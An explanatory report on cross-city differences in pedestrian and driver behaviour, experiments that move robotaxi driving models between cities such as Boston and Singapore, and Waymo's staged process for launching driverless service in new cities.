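The average walking speed across countries was 1.20 metres a second, ranging from 0.88 in Chile and Japan to 1.69 in China. At those speeds, crossing a 7-metre road takes about 8 seconds in Chile and Japan and 4 in China. Pedestrians took an average of 3.2 seconds to start crossing, ranging from 1.6 in China to 6.4 in Qatar. If these figures are right, a forecast tuned to Japanese walkers would place a Chinese pedestrian about half as far across the road as they really were.

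The figures may be unreliable. In the dashcam videos, people in Japan walked 20% more slowly than people in Germany, but in the headset experiment they walked slightly faster. Pelé, Deneubourg and Sueur (2018), in *Decision-making processes underlying pedestrian behaviours at signalised crossings*, watched groups of at least ten people cross at three sites in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya. They found no significant difference in crossing speed between the sites, whereas the dashcam figure for France is 30% higher than for Japan.

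The results probably differ because the methods recorded people in different situations. People in the headset experiment were crossing between moving cars and had a reason to hurry, while many people in the dashcam videos may be strolling past a car that has stopped at a red light. Japan also has a median age of 49.5, so a camera on an ordinary street there will film many older people. The results for waiting time are more consistent. People in Japan waited 4.6 seconds in the videos, well above the world average, and the Tokyo participants in the headset experiment also waited longer than the German participants.

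The choice of filters also affects the ranking. The earlier *Understanding global pedestrian behaviour in 565 cities with dashcam videos on YouTube* (Alam, Martens and colleagues, 2025) discarded every speed above 1.42 metres a second to remove skateboarders and cyclists. *Pedestrian Planet* raised the limit to 2.5. The earlier limit would have excluded a pedestrian moving at China's average speed of 1.69 metres a second.

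Two countries can also have similar initiation times for different reasons. The time was 3.42 seconds in Bangladesh and 3.40 in the Netherlands. Dutch pedestrians have well-marked crossings and clear priority. In Bangladesh, where formal crossings are scarce, people look for a gap, speed up, or stop halfway to let vehicles pass. A robotaxi built around Dutch behaviour could mistake someone waiting in the middle of the road until the next lane clears for someone who has decided not to cross.

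National averages also hide large differences within a country. In Brazil, people stood 3.3 seconds longer at night than by day, and in Japan 2.5 seconds longer by day than at night, while the standard deviation between countries was only 0.87 seconds. Either the hour of the day matters more than the country or the measurements are very noisy. In either case, a national figure would be a poor guide to one street at one hour. National statistics also explain little. The correlation between walking speed and the rate of traffic deaths was 0.18, so one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other.

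Age and street equipment can have bigger effects than nationality. *Pedestrian Planet* cites a study in São Paulo of 1,911 people with an average age of 70, who walked at 0.75 metres a second, slower than the average for any country in the videos. It also cites a study of countdown timers at crossings, which found that 66% of pedestrians started during the clearance phase, after the walk signal had ended, compared with 22% at crossings without a timer. A city that installs these timers could make its junctions harder for a turning robotaxi.

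The dashcam collection has since grown to 36,204 hours of video from 10,538 towns and cities (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026, *CROWD*). That averages about three and a half hours for each place, and only 158 places have more than 28 hours. A few hours may cover only a handful of routes on one or two days. Many of the long videos also come from channels that people play as relaxing background, which may favour pleasant streets. *CROWD* excludes crashes and other incidents because the clips people share online are mostly of unusual events. This gives a better picture of ordinary driving, but it leaves out rare behaviour that a robotaxi also has to handle.

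### Red lights and the right to cross

*The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) collects counts of pedestrians crossing against the signal in several Chinese cities. In Changsha, 18.5% of 31,649 pedestrians did so. In Yulin, a study of 3,460 people found that 23% of those walking alone and 30% of those in groups crossed on red.

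The figures Wang and colleagues review don't support their conclusion that the problem is especially serious in China, or their claim that the chance of a pedestrian running a red light is as high as 70%. The highest figures come from questionnaires: 77% of 500 people in Shanghai said they ran red lights at least occasionally, and 60% of 425 in Xi'an approved of doing so. Neither figure measures how likely a pedestrian is to run the light at a given crossing. The review also reports that a third of pedestrians in Lille, in northern France, ran the red light, more than in Changsha or Yulin. The studies all used different kinds of junction, and a narrow street with little traffic will tempt more people to cross on red than a wide one.

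The law on crossing varies at least as much as the habit:

- **London.** Britain has no general offence of jaywalking. People may cross almost any road other than a motorway where they like, even when the pedestrian signal is red. Since 2022 the Highway Code has told drivers to give way to people waiting to cross a road that the driver is turning into.
- **New York.** Since February 2025, people have been allowed to cross outside a crosswalk or against the signal, but they must yield to traffic that has the right of way.
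- **Los Angeles and San Francisco.** California still has rules on where to cross, but since 2023 police may stop a pedestrian for breaking them only if there is an immediate danger of a collision.
- **Singapore.** Crossing within 50 metres of a pedestrian crossing without using it is an offence. Wang and colleagues report that the authorities fined 2,049 jaywalkers in a single quarter in the early 2010s.

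These laws seem to be a weak guide to what people do. In a 2014 poll that Wang and colleagues cite, only 13% of Americans said they had never jaywalked, though most of the country still banned it. In a 2013 poll in Britain, where jaywalking was legal, nearly half of respondents said they crossed without regard to the signals. The questions differed, so the polls can't show which country's pedestrians were more obedient, but many Americans jaywalked despite the bans.

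For a robotaxi, the law matters most after a crash, when it helps decide who was at fault. While driving, the car has to be ready for someone to step out against the signal in any of these cities, though enforcement may make this rarer in Singapore than in London.

### What drivers expect of one another

Drivers have local habits too. *Every city's drivers have quirks*, a 2021 Los Angeles Times article, compares several American cities. In Palo Alto, cars will often stop for a pedestrian who has barely stepped into the road. In Pittsburgh or Chicago, they may not stop even for one who has stepped into the crosswalk. Pedestrians in Los Angeles wait for the walk sign, while in San Francisco only some do. Both cities are under the same state law, so the law can't explain that difference. The article gives no counts, so these contrasts are a reporter's impressions, though people who have driven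 in these cities would probably recognize them.

If people step out only when they expect a car to stop, as Millard-Ball's argument implies, pedestrians should step out more readily in Palo Alto, where drivers yield more often, than in Pittsburgh. A robotaxi that always stops would fit in with Palo Alto's drivers. In Pittsburgh, the driver behind might not expect it to stop, and on a road with several lanes, a driver in the next lane could pass the stopped robotaxi and hit the pedestrian, which is called a multiple-threat crash. Always stopping may therefore be less safe in cities where human drivers don't do the same.

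In Pittsburgh, the first driver waiting to turn left often goes as soon as the light turns green, before the oncoming cars move. This "Pittsburgh left" is illegal but common. If a robotaxi at the front of the oncoming queue accelerates at 2 metres per second squared as soon as its light changes, it covers the 10 metres to the middle of the junction in about three seconds and may meet the turning car there. A system that has learned from cities without the habit will give this turn a very low probability, while one that has learned the habit can hold back for a second, as local drivers do. The situation is more awkward when the robotaxi is the one turning left, because following local custom would break the law, but the drivers behind may lose patience if it waits.

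Customs on sharing lanes also vary. California lets motorcyclists ride between lanes of cars, which most American states forbid, so a robotaxi there has to expect motorcycles in spaces that are normally empty elsewhere. In much of South-East Asia, motorcycles routinely fill those spaces. *Pedestrian Planet* found that pedestrians waited longer before crossing in countries where motorcycles were more common. The correlation was only 0.25, but Indonesia, Cambodia and the Philippines all had initiation times above 5 seconds. The paper suggests that people find motorcycles harder to predict, in which case a driving system may too.

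Argo AI, a driverless-car company that Ford and Volkswagen backed with nearly $4 billion, made learning these habits a central part of its plan. In 2021 it was testing in Miami, Austin, Pittsburgh, Detroit, Palo Alto, Washington and Munich, with two trained people in every car. Its chief executive, Bryan Salesky, told the Los Angeles Times that cars without reasonably "naturalistic" driving skills would make people mad. He said that among Argo's first cities, pedestrians were least predictable in Miami's South Beach, where crowds move between hotels, restaurants and nightclubs every night. The company planned to begin there with a "geonet", a small network of approved streets where the software would learn the signs, laws and local driving habits, and then add streets one by one. Argo closed in October 2022, before it could show whether testing in many cities at once makes it easier to move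 a system to a new one.

Human drivers also struggle when they drive somewhere unfamiliar. Alam, Martens and colleagues cite research on Americans driving in Europe, where junctions without signals have different signs and priority rules. The Americans took more risks at first, apparently because they were still following the rules they knew. Robotaxi software will probably need time to adjust too, but once engineers have taught it a local rule, every car in the fleet has it.

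### How people treat a car with no driver

People might also behave differently because the car has no driver. *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (Kalatian and Farooq, 2020) tested this with 180 people at four places around Toronto. Participants stood at a virtual crossing and started to cross when they felt safe. The traffic was all human-driven, all automated or mixed, and participants could recognise the automated cars by the empty driver's seat and the lidar box on the roof.

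People waited longer to cross when the cars were automated, and longest in mixed traffic. In the researchers' neural network, the chance that a waiting person would start crossing at any given moment was about 35% lower in fully automated traffic than in human-driven traffic, and about 40% lower in mixed traffic. They suggest that having two kinds of car made people less certain. Mixed traffic is the most relevant condition for robotaxis, since every city that has them today also has far more human drivers.

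This effect is uncertain. A simpler, more standard statistical model fitted to the same crossings showed no significant effect of automation. Kalatian and Farooq think the simpler model couldn't capture a complicated relationship, which is possible, but the neural network was not a strong model either. Given two crossings, it correctly identified the person who would set off sooner 62% of the time, compared with 57% for the simpler model and 50% for chance. In the neural network's results, previous experience with virtual reality also changed people's waits by about as much as automation did.

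The experiment was also poorly suited to finding people who take advantage of a cautious car. To study only safe crossings, the researchers removed every crossing in which a car reached the pedestrian's path within 1.5 seconds of the pedestrian leaving it. This may have excluded people who stepped out close in front of an automated car, trusting it to brake. The result therefore shows that people who cross carefully may become more careful, but others may have become bolder, as the Australian and Chinese surveys would suggest.

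Street layout and the operator's choices also change how long people wait. Zou, Ogle and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings*, asked people to cross a virtual four-lane road where some of the automated cars would not give way. People spent less time at the kerb if the road had a median or a central turning lane where they could pause. They also waited less when cars showed a yellow light to signal they were ready to negotiate, and longer when the researchers added groups of cars with blue lights that would not stop. The experiment had no human-driven cars for comparison, so it can't show the effect of removing the driver. The results suggest that people in one city could learn to treat two companies' robotaxis differently if one company's cars give way more readily.

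Researchers have studied how pedestrians react to driverless cars on real streets by hiding a driver inside the seat of an ordinary car, so that it appears to drive itself. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) summarises several of these "ghost driver" studies. Some pedestrians tested the car's reactions or took photographs. In one study people avoided it, and in another some deliberately blocked its way or shouted abuse. A robotaxi would probably lose time when people test or block it, and gain a little when they avoid it.

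Robotaxis were new to the people in all of these encounters, but people in Phoenix have shared the road with them since 2020. Someone who has seen a hundred robotaxis is unlikely to still photograph them, and may know exactly how early they brake. To separate curiosity from habit, researchers would have to film the same crosswalks for several years, in a city like Phoenix and in one where the cars have only just arrived, and compare how people step out in front of robotaxis and ordinary cars.

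## Experiments that move a driving model from one city to another

Local differences in how people walk and drive matter to a robotaxi only if they make its software drive worse. Researchers can test this by training a driving model on recordings from one city and running it in another. The models nearly always do worse in the new city, but how much worse depends heavily on the scoring method. Almost none of the tests include pedestrians.

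### How the tests work

Domain shift is the difference between the data a model was trained on and the conditions where it is used. Singapore's traffic keeps left and some of its lanes are narrower than Boston's, so a model trained only on Boston data has no examples of either. Researchers call it zero-shot transfer when they run that model in Singapore without further training, and adaptation when they first change the model using data from Singapore, such as recordings, a map or camera images.

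The score can come from an open-loop or a closed-loop test. An open-loop test replays a human driver's trip, and the model plans a path at each moment without controlling the car. The usual score, average displacement error, is the distance between the model's path and the human's, averaged over several points in the next few seconds. A planner that always steers 2 degrees too far to the right would be 0.35 metres off after 10 metres, which is a good score, and the test then puts the car back on the human's path and starts again. In a closed-loop test, the model's decisions move a simulated car, so the same planner would be 3.5 metres off after 100 metres, the width of a lane.

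Open-loop tests can also give good driving a low score. If the human waited for the second gap in traffic and the model safely takes the first, the two paths differ by many metres. Closed-loop tests avoid this, but they need simulated road users. Some simulators replay the recorded cars, which keep driving even if the model's car is in their way. Others make the cars react, so the result depends on how realistic the reactions are.

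Researchers can compare cities using three public datasets of driving recordings. nuScenes covers Boston and Singapore, and nuPlan covers Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Argoverse 2, from Argo AI, covers six American cities, including Pittsburgh and Miami. Singapore is the only city in the three datasets where traffic keeps left, so researchers often use it as an example of a very different city.

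### How much a model loses

In *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language planners, which are general models for images and text that researchers retrain to output a driving path. They report that a planner trained in Boston had an average path error of 0.15 metres there and 1.13 metres in Singapore.

Their main results look quite different. The table shows three planners' average error in metres over the next three seconds, before any adaptation. The planners in the Singapore column were trained in Boston, and those in the Miami column were trained in Pittsburgh.

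| Planner | Boston (home) | Singapore | Pittsburgh (home) | Miami |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-VL | 1.96 | 4.51 | 1.87 | 5.12 |
| Qwen2-VL | 2.17 | 5.02 | 1.81 | 4.95 |
| PaliGemma2 | 1.82 | 4.45 | 2.40 | 4.72 |

Here the error in Singapore is slightly more than double that in Boston. The opening figure probably comes from a different set-up, and it is a poor guide to how much performance usually drops in a new city. These planners also performed poorly in the city where they were trained. For comparison, UniAD, a research planner built for driving, has an error of 0.94 metres on nuScenes on a similar measure.

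Performance drops about as much from Pittsburgh to Miami as from Boston to Singapore, although only the move to Singapore changes the side of the road people drive on. Some of the drop in Miami may come from the data format rather than the city. In one scene, the unadapted planner sent the car 15 metres sideways when it should have gone 27 metres forward, because it was using nuScenes's coordinate axes on Argoverse 2 data.

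Cui and colleagues also found that planners retrained in the standard way made almost no use of their cameras. Replacing every image with a plain grey one changed the path error by less than 1%. The text prompt gave the car's speed, its distance to the car in front and that car's speed, which were enough to predict the next three seconds. A planner can therefore do well in an open-loop test without seeing the road. When the researchers removed these numbers and supplied three successive camera frames, switching to grey images raised the error by 172% to 442%. Elsewhere they report an increase of only 18% for one of the same planners, so it is unclear how much the changes increased the planners' use of their cameras.

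### Practising on a map of the new city

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, measured the loss in closed loop and then removed most of it without any recordings of people driving in the new city. Their method, NOMAD, adapts a policy, the rule that turns what a car observes into its next movement. To move a policy from Boston to Singapore, it works as follows:

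1. A starting policy learns to imitate human drivers from 3,200 nine-second scenes recorded in Boston.
2. The researchers supply a lane-by-lane map of Singapore, with rough figures for traffic density and speed.
3. A simple program fills pieces of the map with cars. It draws a traffic density at random, spaces the cars out along the lanes, gives each a speed averaging 85% of the local limit and picks a goal further along the road, about nine seconds' drive away. It makes eight scenes for each piece of map, or 25,600 in all.
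4. The policy drives every car in these scenes at once, which is called self-play because it practises against copies of itself. A car gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. Over a billion steps, training adjusts the policy to earn more points.
5. Training also subtracts a penalty when the new policy moves away from the Boston one.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It adds up p × ln(p/q) over all possible movements, where p is the Boston policy's probability for a movement and q is the new policy's. If the Boston policy gives two movements a 50% chance each, the penalty is 0 when the new policy does the same, 0.83 when it cuts one of them to 5%, and 1.96 when it cuts one to 0.5%. The researchers multiplied the penalty by 0.08, so the policy can drop a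 Boston habit, such as keeping right, only where it gains more points than the weighted penalty takes away. Larger weights gave more human-like driving but fewer successes, and smaller weights did the reverse.

In Singapore, the Boston policy reached its goal in 42% of scenes without adaptation. NOMAD raised this to between 87% and 94%, depending on which stage of training the researchers picked.

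A car could swerve and brake wildly and still count as successful if it reached its goal, so the researchers also scored realism, using a method from a Waymo research challenge. The simulator runs each scene several times and records nine measurements for each car, including its speed, acceleration, turning, distance to other objects and distance to the road edge. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when these values are closer to those of the human drivers recorded in the same scene. Collisions and leaving the road count double.

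Recorded human driving scored 0.858 in Singapore, while a car that kept a constant speed scored 0.615. The Boston policy scored 0.680 and NOMAD 0.757 to 0.770, so NOMAD closed roughly half the gap between the Boston policy and human drivers. NOMAD raised the part of the score that covers the road edge from about 0.55 to 0.87 but lowered the part that covers speed, acceleration and turning from 0.51 to 0.42, which means the adapted cars stayed on the road much better but moved less like human drivers. Self-play that neither started from the Boston policy nor was kept close to it reached 99% success but a realism score of only 0.65 to 0.70.

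Most of NOMAD's gain, from 42% to over 90%, came from improving a policy that already drove poorly in Boston, where it succeeded in only 55.8% of scenes. Moving to Singapore lowered its success rate by about 13 percentage points. The Singapore map still mattered, because a policy trained by self-play only in Boston did clearly worse in Singapore than NOMAD. The test is also easy to pass, since a car only has to get within 2 metres of its goal in nine seconds and can still succeed if it clips another car and carries on.

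NOMAD also uses some local data. The researchers took the traffic density from the Singapore recordings. Their maps had no speed limits, so they used the highest starting speed of the recorded cars. A city's traffic sensors could supply the density and its road signs the speed limits. Moderate errors in the density made almost no difference.

The generated scenes didn't closely resemble real traffic. Nearly all the cars were moving at the start, compared with half in the recordings, and the typical distance to the nearest car was 124 metres instead of 27. A simple classifier could tell generated scenes from recorded ones almost perfectly. Training on the generated scenes still helped, which suggests that the policy learned mostly from the road layout. The policy struggled where the map was missing information. For example, the map didn't mark kerbside parking, and in one scene with many parked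 vehicles the adapted car drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

### Choosing a regional expert or training on 20 local scenes

NOMAD trains a new policy for each city. Keeping several regional versions of a planner and choosing the most suitable one on arrival would take less training. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (*To Route or to Adapt?*, 2026) tested this approach with a planner that had four sets of regional adjustments, or experts: two for university campuses, one for a suburb and one for a closed test site. They ran it on three new maps near Nagoya, Japan, covering a research campus, a suburb and an open park.

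The researchers tried eight ways of picking an expert for each scene. None beat using the Nagoya campus expert everywhere, and six did significantly worse. The researchers measured how far the planned path strayed sideways over eight seconds, which averaged 13.7 metres with the Nagoya expert. Picking the best expert for every scene with hindsight would have cut that by only 0.9 metres.

Training on the new region helped much more. The researchers trained the planner on 20 scenes from the suburb, mixed with 200 scenes from the regions it already knew. In separate test scenes, the average sideways distance on the three new maps fell from 12.4 metres to 6.9. The training needed no recorded driving because it scored each planned path against the map and route. Training on the 20 scenes alone cut the distance further, to between 4 and 6 metres, but made the planner worse in its four old regions,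 by a total of 17 to 38 metres. With the old scenes mixed in, that loss was only 0.9 metres. An operator that trained its software only on a new city could therefore make it worse in the cities it already served.

Sideways distance is a weak measure of driving. Li and colleagues measured it from the line of the lane where the car started, so a plan that correctly follows a bend counts as an error, and a parked car gets a perfect score. In their results, one method that adjusted the planner during use cut the distance to 3.4 metres by planning nearly the same path in every scene. Another moved the car forward only 12 metres in eight seconds. The planner trained on local scenes may have planned to drive too fast. It planned to cover 187 metres in eight seconds, an average of about 52 miles an hour, on maps of a campus, a suburb and a park.

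The same study gives good reason to distrust open-loop gains. On nuPlan, the researchers trained a planner further on three cities and tested it on the fourth. When Singapore was the test city, the average sideways distance in open loop fell from 8.64 metres to 5.60, a 35% improvement. But in closed loop, the planner's overall score there fell from 0.858 to 0.598, and its score for staying on the drivable part of the road fell from 0.97 to 0.76. Closed-loop scores fell in all four cities, significantly in three.

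Singapore may not have been new to this planner either, because the researchers started from a version already trained on nuPlan recordings, which could have included the city. Leaving Singapore out of the extra training barely worsened the planner's results. Its sideways distance was 5.60 metres, compared with 5.10 to 5.61 metres for planners that did get extra training there.

### Adapting with distorted maps, stored examples and live corrections

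Other methods aim to use less local information. Li and colleagues made synthetic training data from existing scenes by rotating lanes by up to 45 degrees, bending centre lines by up to 3 metres and randomly deleting one edge of a lane. On the open park, the hardest of the three new maps, this cut the sideways distance of the part of the planner shared by all regions from 46 metres to 21. Combining that part with the suburban expert cut it to 11 metres, compared with 32 for the Nagoya expert. Of the three distortions, rotation helped most. The result fits NOMAD's, since both methods let the model practise on unfamiliar road shapes without adding any human driving.

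*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds a library of examples to a planner that works from camera images. Each entry pairs the planner's internal description of a driving situation with a path from a recorded human trip. RoCA compares each new scene with the library and predicts a path from the entries most like it. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

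In the simplest case, with one stored example and no noise, the uncertainty is 1 − k², where k is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the new scene and the example. A similarity of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of 0.19, and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99. A street in a new city that resembles nothing in the library therefore gets a high uncertainty. RoCA gives uncertain scenes a different weight in training, and it can also use the uncertainty to pick out the scenes in a new city that are most worth labelling. Where a city has no labels, RoCA uses its own predictions as labels.

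Yasarla and colleagues report that adapting with RoCA works significantly better than ordinary retraining in the new city. Using predictions as labels is risky, though, because if all the stored paths came from places that drive on the right, the closest match to a Singapore street may still be on the wrong side of the road. Uncertainty would have to be high enough in such cases to stop the planner from learning from that path.

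Cui and colleagues tried to find where in a planner the loss arises. They ran three planners on similar scenes from Boston and Singapore, copied one part of each planner's internal state from the Boston run into the Singapore run, and measured how far the planned path moved. A large movement meant that part carried much of the difference between the cities. In two of the three planners, image information mattered most in the first few layers and text positions in the middle layers, while the last layers mattered little. Their repair method, MoLaRx, makes the image layers respond similarly to both cities, retrains the middle layers and leaves the rest unchanged.

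MoLaRx cut the average error in Singapore by only 6% to 8%, for example from 4.51 metres to 4.25 with LFM2-VL. That planner's error in Boston fell further, from 1.96 metres to 1.10, so the gap between the cities widened. A cruder method that forced every layer to treat the two cities alike narrowed the gap, but only by making the planner very inaccurate in both, with an error of 9.7 metres in Singapore. The gap between cities is therefore a misleading measure unless researchers also check the planner's error in its home city.

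Test-time adaptation changes the model while the car is driving. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, do this without labels, using the planner's confidence about what its cameras show and whether the position it predicted a moment ago matches where the car is now. Their method adjusts about 30,000 of the 132 million parameters in the driving model UniAD and keeps an adjustment only if it would have improved the earlier prediction. It also holds the parameters close to their recent average.

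Under heavy camera noise, UniAD's path error on nuScenes rose from 0.94 to 1.38 metres, and adaptation reduced it to 1.25. Its collision rate rose from 0.29% to 0.95%, and adaptation reduced it to 0.72%. Across six planners, the method recovered on average 36% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30% of the rise in collisions. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that plays the planned path forward in simulation, it recovered only 9% of the lost score, although there it could make only one adjustment before each plan.

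These experiments distorted the camera images with noise, fog, snow and changes in brightness, but didn't move the planner to a new city. They also used nuScenes recordings of human driving, so the planner could learn what a good driver did by comparing its predicted position with the real one. A robotaxi follows its own plan, so the two positions would nearly match even when the plan was bad. Fang and colleagues do show one closed-loop example, in which the adapted planner avoided a sideswipe that occurred with the unadapted one, but the method's main results come from recordings.

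### What makes the new city harder for the model

The switch between left-hand and right-hand traffic explains little of the average drop in success when a driving model moves between Boston and Singapore. Wang and colleagues tested this by mirroring the Singapore map so that traffic kept right, as in Boston. The Boston policy's success rose only from 42.3% to 44.0%, recovering less than 2 of the 13 points it had lost by moving. A Singapore policy lost 19 points in Boston, and mirroring the Boston map recovered less than 2 of those. NOMAD also helped about as much between Boston and Pittsburgh, which both drive on the right, as between Boston and Singapore. Driving on the wrong side does cause the most alarming failures, including head-on crashes in the researchers' examples.

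The shape of the road explains more. When the Boston policy drove in Singapore, 58% of its runs failed. In 36% of runs the car failed after leaving the road, in 20.5% it only ran out of time, and 3.9% involved a collision. NOMAD cut the share that left the road to 0.9%. In the examples, the Boston policy treated narrow Singapore lanes as wider ones and drifted off them. When the Singapore policy drove in Boston, a third of its runs only ran out of time, much as a robotaxi might get stuck in a new city without hitting anything.

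Places close to each other can be very different to drive in. The three Japanese test maps are all within about 17 kilometres of the Nagoya campus, yet the Nagoya expert strayed by 32 metres on average in the open park and by less than 5 metres on the other two. Part of the gap may come from the park's paths bending away from the starting lane. In another test by Li and colleagues, on dense city streets near the Hongo campus in Tokyo, the Hongo expert did worst of the four.

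NOMAD's cars have no cameras and get the positions of lanes and other vehicles from the simulator. The Boston policy still did worse in Singapore, so appearance can't be essential to the loss. Planners that use cameras have an additional problem. Cui and colleagues picked a Boston street and a Singapore street that looked nearly the same to their model, both three-lane roads through office parks. The unadapted planner's error at the end of its path was 0.90 metres in Boston and 4.18 metres in Singapore. They think the planner had learned driving patterns for each city that small local cues triggered. Another possible reason is that Singapore drives on the left and Boston on the right, so similar images would call for different paths. One pair of streets isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

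Local behaviour is the hardest cause to test. Wang and colleagues trained another policy with everything NOMAD had plus 3,200 recordings of people driving in Singapore, and it did only slightly better. This is weak evidence that a model can learn nearly everything it needs to know about a city from a map, because all of nuPlan's Singapore recordings come from a single district, and the typical test scene had three vehicles on about 10 kilometres of lanes. With so little traffic, cars seldom have to negotiate with each other, so local manners could hardly affect the result. The researchers list driving culture as something that a map doesn't capture.

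### Research models, commercial fleets and missing pedestrians

These percentages don't estimate how a commercial robotaxi would do in a new city. The 3,200 Boston scenes add up to eight hours of driving, a tiny fraction of what Waymo's fleet does in a day. Imitation learning needs a lot of data, and a model trained in only one city can't separate local driving habits from general ones. An operator with cars in a dozen cities already has experience with many kinds of junction. Wang and colleagues cite a claim by Wayve, a British developer of driving software, that its large models can drive without local recordings in cities similar to their training data, but need them where traffic is very different. If so, the loss would be smaller for a big fleet, though not zero.

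The research models are also incomplete. Li and colleagues measured their model's plans before the safety gate, a separate check that rejects dangerous paths. Commercial cars have such checks, along with a detailed map, remote assistants and engineers who correct faults over months of testing. Li and colleagues' basic planner, with its regional experts, has driven a real car twice, on a course in a region it had trained on. It completed the first run, but on the second the car crept 72 metres at no more than 0.23 metres a second and then stopped. The versions adapted to new regions have not driven a real car.

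The tests are too small to measure how often rare crashes happen. NOMAD's main test set has 800 nine-second scenes, or two hours of traffic. A policy that fails in 8% of them is far too unreliable for public roads, but even one that failed in none could still crash a thousand times as often as a human driver, because human injury crashes are typically hundreds of thousands of miles apart. These experiments are better for finding which changes help a model move to a new city, such as practice on local road shapes, than for deciding when it is safe to remove the safety driver.

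Pedestrians barely appear in these experiments. The cars in NOMAD share the road only with other vehicles, although the typical piece of the Singapore map contains about 20 crosswalks. Li and colleagues couldn't measure collisions because their 20 local scenes contain no other road users. Cui and colleagues matched their Boston and Singapore scenes by the car's speed, its distance to the vehicle in front and that vehicle's speed, but not by whether anyone was crossing. Fang and colleagues report a single collision rate that doesn't separate collisions with people from collisions with cars.

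Even when a recording includes pedestrians, an open-loop test can't show how they and the car would work out who goes first at a crosswalk, because the recorded people don't react to the model's plan. The best evidence about moving a pedestrian forecast between cities is still the headset experiment in Saarbrücken and Tokyo. Researchers could add simulated pedestrians to the crosswalks on NOMAD's maps and let them step out, wait or follow one another. But the maps include lanes, not local pedestrians' habits, so someone would still have to film people in the city.

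## How operators test a new city before removing the safety driver

The planners in those experiments could fail hundreds of scenes without hurting anyone. But an operator entering a new city must decide when its cars can carry passengers without a safety driver before it knows how often they will crash there. Waymo has made this decision more often than any other American company and has described its method in some detail, but it publishes almost none of the results for individual cities.

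### Choosing the city

Operators judge how difficult a city is before they send any cars. In 2016 Chris Ludwick of Waymo and several coworkers spent eight hours driving around Phoenix, taking notes on construction zones, roundabouts and road laws, according to Tech Brew's *Why some robotaxi companies are looking for their Goldilocks cities*. They wanted a city that was fairly challenging but not impossible. Many of Phoenix's main roads have three lanes each way and speed limits of up to 45 miles an hour, so a car turning left may have to cross three lanes of fast traffic. But its roads are newer than those in older American cities, fewer people walk or cycle, and there is no snow or ice. Waymo could therefore work on some hard manoeuvres without mastering all of them before it sold rides.

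Potential profit can draw an operator to a difficult city. Philipp Kampshoff of the consultancy McKinsey told Tech Brew that Manhattan was probably the hardest place in the United States to run robotaxis, and also one of the most profitable. Waymo faced a similar choice in San Francisco and entered slowly. Transport Topics' *Waymo Brings Self-Driving Taxis to San Francisco* reports that Waymo drove there without passengers from 2019 to map the city and learn its traffic, and gave its employees their first driverless rides in March 2022. Full Stack Economics' *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster* reports that Waymo then expanded into downtown Phoenix and the less dense parts of San Francisco, both harder than the Phoenix suburbs but easier than downtown San Francisco.

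### From the first map to a service open to everyone

Waymo now follows the same sequence in each city. It completed the sequence in Dallas in a little over a year. It started in Denver a few months later and still had a waiting list there in November 2026.

| Stage | Dallas | Denver | What Waymo can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping, then testing with a specialist | Testing under way by July 2025 | From autumn 2025 | How often the specialist takes over, and what is unusual about local driving |
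| Driverless cars, closed to the public | From about the end of 2025 | From July 2026 | How often cars get stuck with nobody at the wheel |
| Rides for invited members of the public | From February 2026 | From September 2026 | How the cars cope with more trips and more kinds of destination |
| Open to everyone | 4 August 2026 | Not yet | How a larger fleet copes at busy times |

Operators start by mapping the city. Staff manually drive cars with the full set of sensors through the streets, and engineers use the recordings to build a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, crosswalks and signals. Waymo planned to begin this way in Germany, with specialists at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

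The software then drives while a specialist sits ready to take over. Waymo had reached preliminary testing in Dallas by the end of July 2025 (Gullapalli, *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Dallas by 2026*, 2025) and was at this stage in Charlotte, North Carolina, a year later, with employee rides due next (WSOC-TV, *Specialists behind the wheel as Waymo tests driverless tech in Charlotte*, 2026). During this stage, Waymo compares the car's performance with a "proven baseline" (Waymo, *Safe, Routine, Ready*), looks for anything peculiar to the city, and adjusts the software if needed. The company doesn't define the baseline, which is presumably the record from cities where its cars already drive alone.

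Removing the safety driver is the biggest step, because then nobody in the car can correct a mistake. In Denver, Waymo's employees rode first. Dozens of its new Ojai cars had been carrying them for more than a month when The Colorado Sun (2026) visited in August. Employees are convenient early passengers because they will put up with an odd detour and are few enough for Waymo to keep the fleet small.

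Operators invite riders from among the people who have signed up in the app. Waymo accepted its first invited riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on the same day in February 2026 (Waymo's *Ready to Ride*), and it invites more as the fleet grows.

As in Phoenix, the length of this stage is a poor measure of how hard a city's streets are. Waymo opened Dallas to everyone on 4 August, Houston on 20 August and San Antonio on 14 October, although all three had started together. San Diego and Tampa had their first invited riders in September and opened to everyone on 14 October too, after about six weeks, while San Antonio had taken nearly eight months. Differences between the cities' junctions are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The number of cars available probably matters more, and San Antonio's opening also included rides to the airport.

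Regulators can also delay a launch. Waymo said it was ready to start driverless rides for employees in San Diego a few weeks before it received final approval there in August 2026, according to Aere's *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch in San Diego* (2026).

Waymo hasn't published a pass mark for any of these stages, but it has published a list of what it checks before it lets a version of its software drive alone.

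### What Waymo checks before the specialist leaves

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a 2025 paper by Favarò, Schnelle and seven other Waymo employees, lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to judge safety. Carmakers and regulators usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning that the risk left after every precaution is low enough to accept. Waymo applies the criteria to a particular combination of software, car and locations, so the same software may pass for one set of cities and need more work for another.

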